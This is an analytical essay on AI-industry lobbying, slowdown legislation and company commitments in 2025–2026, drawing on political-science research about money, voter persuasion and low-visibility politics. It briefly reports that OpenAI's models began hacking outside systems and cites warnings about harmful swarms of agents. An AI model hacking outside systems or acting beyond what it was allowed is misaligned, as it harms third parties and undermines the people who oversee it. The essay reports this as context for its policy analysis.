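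Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the government an earlier say over each product. But a company waiting for approval could still use its unreleased model to build the next one, unless the regulator stopped it. Delaying a release would reduce the company's revenue but not necessarily slow its research. The bill might therefore not address the feedback loop that led Amodei to propose a waiting period.

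The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which would give them another reason to wait when unsure about a model. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a disastrous swarm of agents might be possible within 6 to 12 months. If the new Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, about ten months after the end of that period.

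The government already has some ability to stop or delay models at short notice without a new AI law. Before the employees' letter, it had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. Because the government forced these delays, they are little evidence of whether the companies would slow down voluntarily.

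### What the companies did

Anthropic has taken the clearest voluntary step by delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports his claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

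Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and already planned to use its computers for later stages of training. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the question if they are allowed to examine its training schedule and publish what they find.

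Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" for research on improving later models. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to require. A long wait that binds only Anthropic would help its competitors, which could explain the difference. But such a small voluntary step is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

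These measures also benefit Anthropic commercially, because a reputation for caution helps it hire scarce researchers. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He hopes this will push competitors to copy the practices. Mowshowitz, who supports much of Amodei's proposed legislation, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to lead on safety, which encourages everyone else to go faster.

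Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. The draft bill it circulated in October let evaluators certify themselves and required the government to go to court before blocking a model. In a November essay, Amodei called for testing by government agencies or by organizations they license, which would fix the first defect. He also wrote that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free "to go further in most areas". Anthropic's position changed after strong criticism of the October draft. But an essay commits a company to less than a bill does, so Anthropic's next legislative proposal will better show whether its lobbyists ask for what its chief executive describes.

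The others have given up less, at least in public. Brockman and his wife donated to Leading the Future fourteen months before he signed OpenAI's call for limits. They have since stopped giving, which is consistent with a change of mind, but employee anger was also a reason. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its public share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On the day Brockman signed the White House accord, OpenAI announced many products meant to make AI more independent, and The New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

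Musk backed the direction of Amodei's first essay, but his company xAI had sued to stop Colorado's AI Act earlier in the year. In 2025, Google's lobbyists had urged the Senate to keep the moratorium on state AI laws. These actions suggest that a leader's statements are a poor guide to what the company's lawyers and lobbyists will do. They don't prove that the leaders are insincere about a slowdown, because Colorado's law did not limit development and the moratorium fight came before the alarming events of 2026.

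Lobbying records cannot yet settle this, because companies will not report their federal lobbying for the last quarter of 2026 until January 2027. Even then, the reports will not show which side each company took on the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts. Endorsements, suggested amendments and testimony will be better evidence. Sacks's charge would fit a developer that praises the general idea of a slowdown but tries to remove every provision that would delay its own models. It would not fit a developer that accepts a delay long enough that it loses customers.

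Congress passed no law in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays. This is weak evidence about the companies' sincerity, because Congress rarely acts so quickly, much of that time fell during an election campaign, and the president preferred self-policing. It does show that support from the heads of the leading developers was not enough to get a slowdown, even though their companies would bear much of its cost. An industry may therefore be better able to block a law than to get one passed.

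The companies' spending on computing power is harder to reconcile with their words. Anthropic completed its public share offering on November 19, raising $81 billion, eleven days before Amodei announced the training delay. It has also committed to spending many times that sum, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic can use the same computers to serve customers or study safety, so the spending does not prove that it wants to race. But if it must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it trains new models, a longer delay will be harder to afford. VandeHei and Allen reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already want to stop training new models, but a company with such large bills might have trouble stopping even if its leaders agreed.

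## What the cases share and what research says about money and policy

Between 2023 and 2026, the AI industry won some of its largest political fights and lost others. Here are ten of them, with a rough judgment of how likely ordinary voters were to notice each one.

| Fight | Date | What was at stake | Who wanted weaker limits | Visibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for foundation models | Late 2023 | Binding duties on developers | France, Germany, Italy, Mistral, Aleph Alpha | Low | Fewer duties, but binding |
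| SB 1047 | 2024 | Safety duties and a ban on releasing dangerous models | Most large developers, venture capital firms | Moderate | Vetoed |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | May–July 2025 | Nearly all state AI laws | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Low | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| SB 53 | 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Trade associations | Low | Became law, much weaker than SB 1047 |
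| RAISE Act | June–December 2025 | Duties much like those in SB 1047 | Venture capital firms, startup groups | Low | Became law without its release ban |
| EU delay | July 2025–July 2026 | Rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Large European companies, technology trade associations | Low | Delay for high-risk systems only |
| Federal preemption | November 2025–December 2026 | State laws on frontier AI | Trade associations, the White House, Leading the Future | Moderate | No federal law |
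| Alex Bores's primary | June 2026 | A House seat for the RAISE Act's co-author | Leading the Future | High in one district | Bores lost to another supporter of regulation |
| Data centers | 2026 | Permission to build | Developers, construction unions | High | Industry lost 40 of 41 local votes but helped stop several state bills |
| Calls for a slowdown | July–December 2026 | Waiting periods and a power to block training | David Sacks, some investors | Moderate | A voluntary accord, but no law |

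In the United States, the industry was better at stopping or softening new rules than at removing existing state rules. It got a veto of SB 1047 and a rewrite of the RAISE Act, but it failed twice to persuade Congress to override state laws. In the EU, by contrast, companies won a delay to a law that had already passed.

Ten fights are too few to separate the effect of money from the other differences between them. The fights also influenced each other. Governor Hochul, for example, copied California's SB 53 into the RAISE Act. Research on other industries covers many more cases, though most of it predates super PACs.

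### Whether the richer side wins

The largest study of lobbying in Washington, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), found almost no relationship between money and success. It followed 98 federal policy issues for four years, starting around 2000. The researchers chose the issues at random, conducted more than 300 interviews and collected data on over 1,200 organizations, according to an earlier paper from the same project, *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007).

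On the 64 issues where opposing sides could be compared, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47% of the time. Both rates are close to chance. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

One reason is that when one side mobilizes and spends money, its opponents do too, so the two sides usually end up with similar resources. Rich organizations also tend to work with poor ones, because a company has money and a consumer group has credibility. Everyone on a side gets the same result, which weakens any link between an organization's wealth and its success.

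A lobbying campaign can fail even without organized opposition. In 1999, telephone companies began a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills, left over from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups joined, nobody organized against them, and only two House members voted no. But the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for the tax cut was gone.

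The failure of that campaign was fairly typical. After four years, policy had not changed on six in ten issues, which generally helps whoever likes things as they are. In 19 issues, one side had far more resources than the other. The richer side got the change it wanted in five of 12 cases, about the same as the rate of change across all 98 issues, but it succeeded in six of the seven cases where it wanted to prevent change. These numbers are small, but they suggest that money is more useful for blocking a law than for passing one.

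The AI industry's record in the United States looks similar. It needed only one governor's veto to stop SB 1047, but overriding state laws required a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Leading the Future also drew a well-funded opponent, Public First, as Baumgartner and colleagues would have expected.

Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of their study, which is that lobbyists often defend policies that earlier lobbyists won. An industry that loses half its current fights may still do very well if existing rules favor it. AI developers started with almost no AI-specific regulation, though mainly because the technology was new rather than because of past lobbying.

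### Small effects and large returns

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) offers an explanation for why companies would spend money if it has so little effect on outcomes. The paper studies energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Kang divided the bills into 538 separate policies, because one bill can contain several and the same policy can move between bills. She then matched the policies to lobbying reports and built a model in which companies on each side decide how much to spend.

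On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang, 2015), a summary of the research, estimates that one group lobbying without opposition would need to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chances by 1.2 points. Yet the average return on lobbying was 137% to 152%, because the policies were worth so much. The major oil companies spent $160 million with over $400 billion at stake, and 0.05% of $400 billion is $200 million, which is more than they spent.

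The same arithmetic applies to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth nearly $2 trillion, so a law that reduced their value by 5% would cost their shareholders about $100 billion. Lowering that law's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $100 million to them, more than the $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on federal races in 2026. The industry's spending could therefore be a good investment even if it almost never changes a result, so its size is not evidence that it works.

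The effect can be much larger in a major fight. Rode studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010 but never passed. The bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. The research used prediction markets to estimate how much each company would gain or lose from the bill, then compared those estimates with the companies' spending on lobbying over it. Lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points, with average returns above 400%. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, lobbying by companies that expected to lose money was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain.

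Kang's average is much lower partly because it covers hundreds of policies, probably including many that were almost certain to pass or fail whatever anyone spent. SB 1047 was more like Waxman-Markey because it was a prominent bill with an uncertain outcome that would have imposed new costs on a few large companies. A 12-point effect would be large for a bill like that, but lobbying would still usually not decide the outcome.

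Returns this high raise the question of why companies don't spend far more, which the economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) tries to answer it. The paper discusses one estimate which implies that $192,000 in campaign contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If political money reliably bought such returns, every large company would give. But about 40% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue (the Fortune 500) had no political action committee, the usual way for a company to organize donations to candidates.

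"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" finds that campaign contributions have little effect on votes in Congress. The paper reviews nearly 40 studies, and in about three quarters of their tests, money had no significant effect or was linked to votes against the donor's interests. It also analyzes House members' voting records from 1978 to 1994, using US Chamber of Commerce scores that run from 0 to 100. An extra $60,000 from business political action committees was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a rise of more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when each member's votes were compared over time. Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes the money look more influential than it is.

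Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore think most political giving is a kind of consumption, more like donating to charity than investing. People give because they care about politics and can afford to. In 2000, the average donor gave about $115, and top corporate executives gave only about 0.05% of their pay.

Some AI donations fit this description, such as those from employees who gave to candidates favoring rules on their own employers. The way some of Leading the Future's donors withdrew also fits. Greg Brockman and Ron Conway stopped or regretted giving after it caused them trouble with people they cared about, which should matter less to someone donating to win a policy worth billions. But an angry workforce can also hurt a business, so someone donating as an investment might have stopped too.

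Neither theory fits the $25 million gifts that started Leading the Future well. In 2000, a political action committee could give a candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle. Super PACs later let a few donors spend $8 million against one candidate, and studies of $10,000 contributions cannot show how spending on that scale affects a legislator who expects to be the next target.

### Persuading voters

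Super PACs spend most of their money trying to influence voters, which is difficult in a general election. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In these experiments, campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters who weren't contacted. On average, mail, phone calls and canvassing had no effect on whom people voted for. Kalla and Broockman guess that television and online ads are no more effective, though fewer experiments have tested them.

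By the end of a general election campaign, most voters know as much as they want to about the candidates, and they mostly vote by party. Campaigns that contact voters several months earlier can change minds, but the effect fades before election day. The exceptions were campaigns that put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters and telling them about a candidate's unpopular positions.

Campaigns had meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. This supports the AI networks' decision to concentrate on primaries, and Leading the Future's ads may have contributed to its spring victories. Its costly defeat in South Carolina's Senate race is consistent with ads having little effect in general elections.

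Data centers are a harder test for the industry because ballot measures are among the contests where campaigns can persuade voters. The industry lost every local vote in Ohio despite its television ads there. The ads may have persuaded some people, but a campaign that could win a close contest can still be far too weak to reverse majorities as large as those in Ohio.

These experiments measure only whether campaigns change votes, not how they affect politicians. Politicians who believe ads work may adjust their positions, which could give a super PAC influence even if its ads don't change votes.

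### Quiet and visible politics

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues that business influence depends mainly on whether the public is watching. Culpepper's 2011 book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules determine who controls large companies, but few voters follow them, so parties and legislatures mostly stay out. That leaves managers and their lobbyists with the most expertise and the fewest opponents. Culpepper concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*).

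Electricity rate rules also get little public attention, and political donations seem to have a large effect on them. Van Orden's *Power Play* examines what happened when states relaxed limits on political donations by electric utilities. The utilities gave only about $45,000 more a year, and the state commissions that set their rates then allowed them about $4 million a year in extra returns. Similar commissions help decide whether data centers or households pay for new power plants, so technology companies may have more success with these commissions than in a local referendum.

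How closely voters follow an issue also explains much of what has happened in AI policy, such as why Hochul accommodated the industry on AI models but not on data centers. In Brussels, where few voters follow legislation, companies got a delay in rules covering hiring and lending systems across the EU.

The moratorium on state AI laws is the clearest exception. The public had barely heard of it, but the industry still lost because governors and attorneys general organized against it. Low public attention therefore favors business mainly when nobody else with resources cares about the issue.

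*When and why does business lose*, a study of EU lobbying, reached a similar conclusion after examining the positions of more than 1,000 organizations on 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful overall than citizen groups, but it could protect its interests when few groups were in conflict or when the elected Parliament had a limited role. When the EU delayed the AI Act, Parliament had a full role and watchdogs fought the changes. This may help explain why trade associations failed to remove the requirement to register certain systems in a public database.

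*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) revises part of Culpepper's earlier argument. It finds that business has become more divided and that individual companies, especially the technology giants, increasingly act for themselves instead of through associations. Governments can then play them off against each other. AI companies fit this description well. Meta built its own super PACs, Anthropic funds the opponents of a group that OpenAI's president helped finance, and developers took different sides on SB 1047.

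He also distinguishes lobbying from structural power, the influence a company has because a government depends on its investment. Ireland built much of its economy around American technology companies, so any Irish government has to consider what they want. The claim of entrenchment is largely about this kind of power. Newsom's concern for California's leading AI companies is the best example among the ten fights, and it would not appear in lobbying reports even if it decided the veto.

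Formal comments to federal agencies are an even less visible way to influence policy. Before an agency makes a rule, it usually has to invite comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests related to AI. It examines whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that others cannot match, which is one way an industry might capture its regulator.

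Tran and colleagues found little sign of it. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as much research. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than individual companies did, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to them. But Tran and colleagues counted citations and did not trace their effect on the final rules. They note other research finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on rules. A company may also cite little because it has already made its case in a private meeting.

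### How much voters care about AI

If Culpepper is right, the industry should lose influence as AI becomes more important to voters. Rogelberg cites a March 2026 NBC News poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But voters can hold that view without basing their vote on it. In the Blue Rose survey, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. "I just am not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters", Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg in June.

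Most voters in NBC's November exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, which suggests that voters had come to care more. But the poll combined the two subjects and asked about them directly, so it does not show that AI jumped from 29th place to near the top in a few months. Annenberg's surveys tracked change more reliably by asking the same question repeatedly. They found that opposition to nearby data centers rose during 2026, but they give little indication of how many people would change their vote.

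Anger about data centers may also do little to help pass a bill on safety testing or training limits, because voters can object to higher electricity prices and still ignore rules on AI models. Rising concern about AI is therefore likely to hurt the industry most in disputes over data centers, at least until voters connect those centers with the risks of the models they run.

### How the predictions fared

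Much of the opposition to limits came before AI companies had large revenues, whereas the entrenchment claim implies that opposition should grow with revenue. OpenAI lobbied the European Commission before it released ChatGPT, and France fought to protect Mistral when it was a tiny startup. Venture capital firms led the campaign against SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic was earning a small fraction of what it earns now.

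In the year that Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold, lobbying by the AI companies grew far more slowly and Leading the Future's donations stopped. Political spending followed the legislative calendar and the election more closely than it followed revenue.

The prediction becomes much harder to test if its defenders reply that investors act on expected revenue, which was enormous from the start. Almost any early spending could then count as a defense of future revenue. Defenders would also need to explain why donations all but stopped while expectations remained so high.

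Opposition should also spread from developers to suppliers, investors and users. Investors joined early and became the industry's most committed defenders. Among suppliers, Nvidia fought mainly for the right to sell chips abroad. Construction unions joined to get work building data centers, which is strong evidence that growth creates new allies.

There is much less evidence from users. The best is the letter in which European companies asked for a delay of the AI Act, but it was more about their ambitions than their dependence on AI. In the United States, no hospital or bank is known to have fought a frontier safety law because it could not manage without AI.

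Businesses that use AI could even end up supporting limits on it. Ball expects AI to threaten established interests in education, health care, finance, law and the media, and warns that these groups could try to influence an AI regulator. A law firm may use AI every day and still want the government to stop a model from giving legal advice. The entrenchment claim gives little basis for predicting whether such a firm's dependence on AI would outweigh its fear of competition from it. Some people at the center of the industry also moved toward supporting regulation, including employees at OpenAI and the heads of several leading developers.

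The industry did not clearly become more successful over time either. Its most complete victory, the veto of SB 1047, came in 2024. In 2025, it weakened two state laws but could not stop them, and its attempts to override state laws failed. In 2026, it won a delay in Europe but lost nearly every local vote on data centers, and Congress considered stricter bills than before.

Counting wins may be unfair to the claim, because the industry's goals became more ambitious. In 2024 it wanted to stop a bill, and by 2025 it wanted Congress to override laws in dozens of states. Research on Washington suggests that the second task is much harder, even for a group with a lot of money, so an industry can become more powerful and still win less often. It is better to compare similar fights. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had much in common, and the industry stopped the first but only weakened the second,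 despite having more money in 2025. That comparison goes against the claim, but New York's governor could also copy a compromise that did not exist when Newsom made his decision.

### Bills that nobody introduces

All of this evidence has a selection problem because it comes from visible disputes. A legislator who expects a bill to fail or to attract a hostile super PAC may never write it. The industry then gets the outcome it wanted without any visible action, and researchers have no vote to count and no lobbying report that mentions the bill.

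An industry can look weaker than it is when fear of it keeps legislators from introducing bills. Suppose legislators want to introduce 100 bills on AI, but fear of the industry stops 40 of them. If the industry defeats half of the remaining 60, its visible success rate is 50%, but it has prevented 70 of the 100 bills. Now suppose the fear grows and stops 70 bills. If the industry defeats 10 of the other 30, its visible success rate falls to 33%, even though it has now prevented 80 of the 100.

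Spending figures have a related bias. Companies spend most when they are worried, so large sums often go to fights they are likely to lose. If they also win easy fights with little spending, money will seem useless even when it helps in every case. Kang warns that her small estimate does not measure what would happen without lobbying, because the presence of lobbyists may keep some policies off the agenda and shape the ones that reach it.

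The selection can also exaggerate an industry's power. Many legislators introduce bills they know will fail in order to make a point. Most of the AI bills that states considered in 2025 failed, but so do most bills on any subject, often for lack of time or interest. It would be wrong to count each failure as a victory for AI companies.

The ten fights in the table were all prominent enough for journalists to cover. If business does best when the public pays little attention, a list of famous disputes will leave out many of its successes. California's bill on discrimination by AI systems died in 2024 without a veto or much national attention, and similar bills have probably died in states with fewer reporters.

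Comparing earlier and later versions of legislation can reveal some hidden influence. Wiener dropped several of SB 1047's main duties when he wrote SB 53. Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act are even easier to follow, because the legislature had already passed the original. In both cases, the final law partly reflected what the author or governor thought the industry would accept, so counting the two signings simply as industry defeats would miss that influence.

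Congress was considering stricter bills by December 2026, which suggests that Leading the Future had not frightened most legislators into silence. Still, nobody knows how many state legislators quietly dropped a bill after watching the campaign against Bores. Researchers could look for such cases by comparing the bills that states introduced before and after August 2025, or by asking legislators and their staff about drafts they abandoned.

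Interviews can reveal influence that voting records don't show. A lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues that a close ally in Congress had voted with him against a bill but would not persuade other members to do the same. The ally was raising money for national elections and wanted donations from business, particularly the high-tech industry. The voting record would show that he opposed the bill, but not that the hope of donations had kept him from leading the fight against it.
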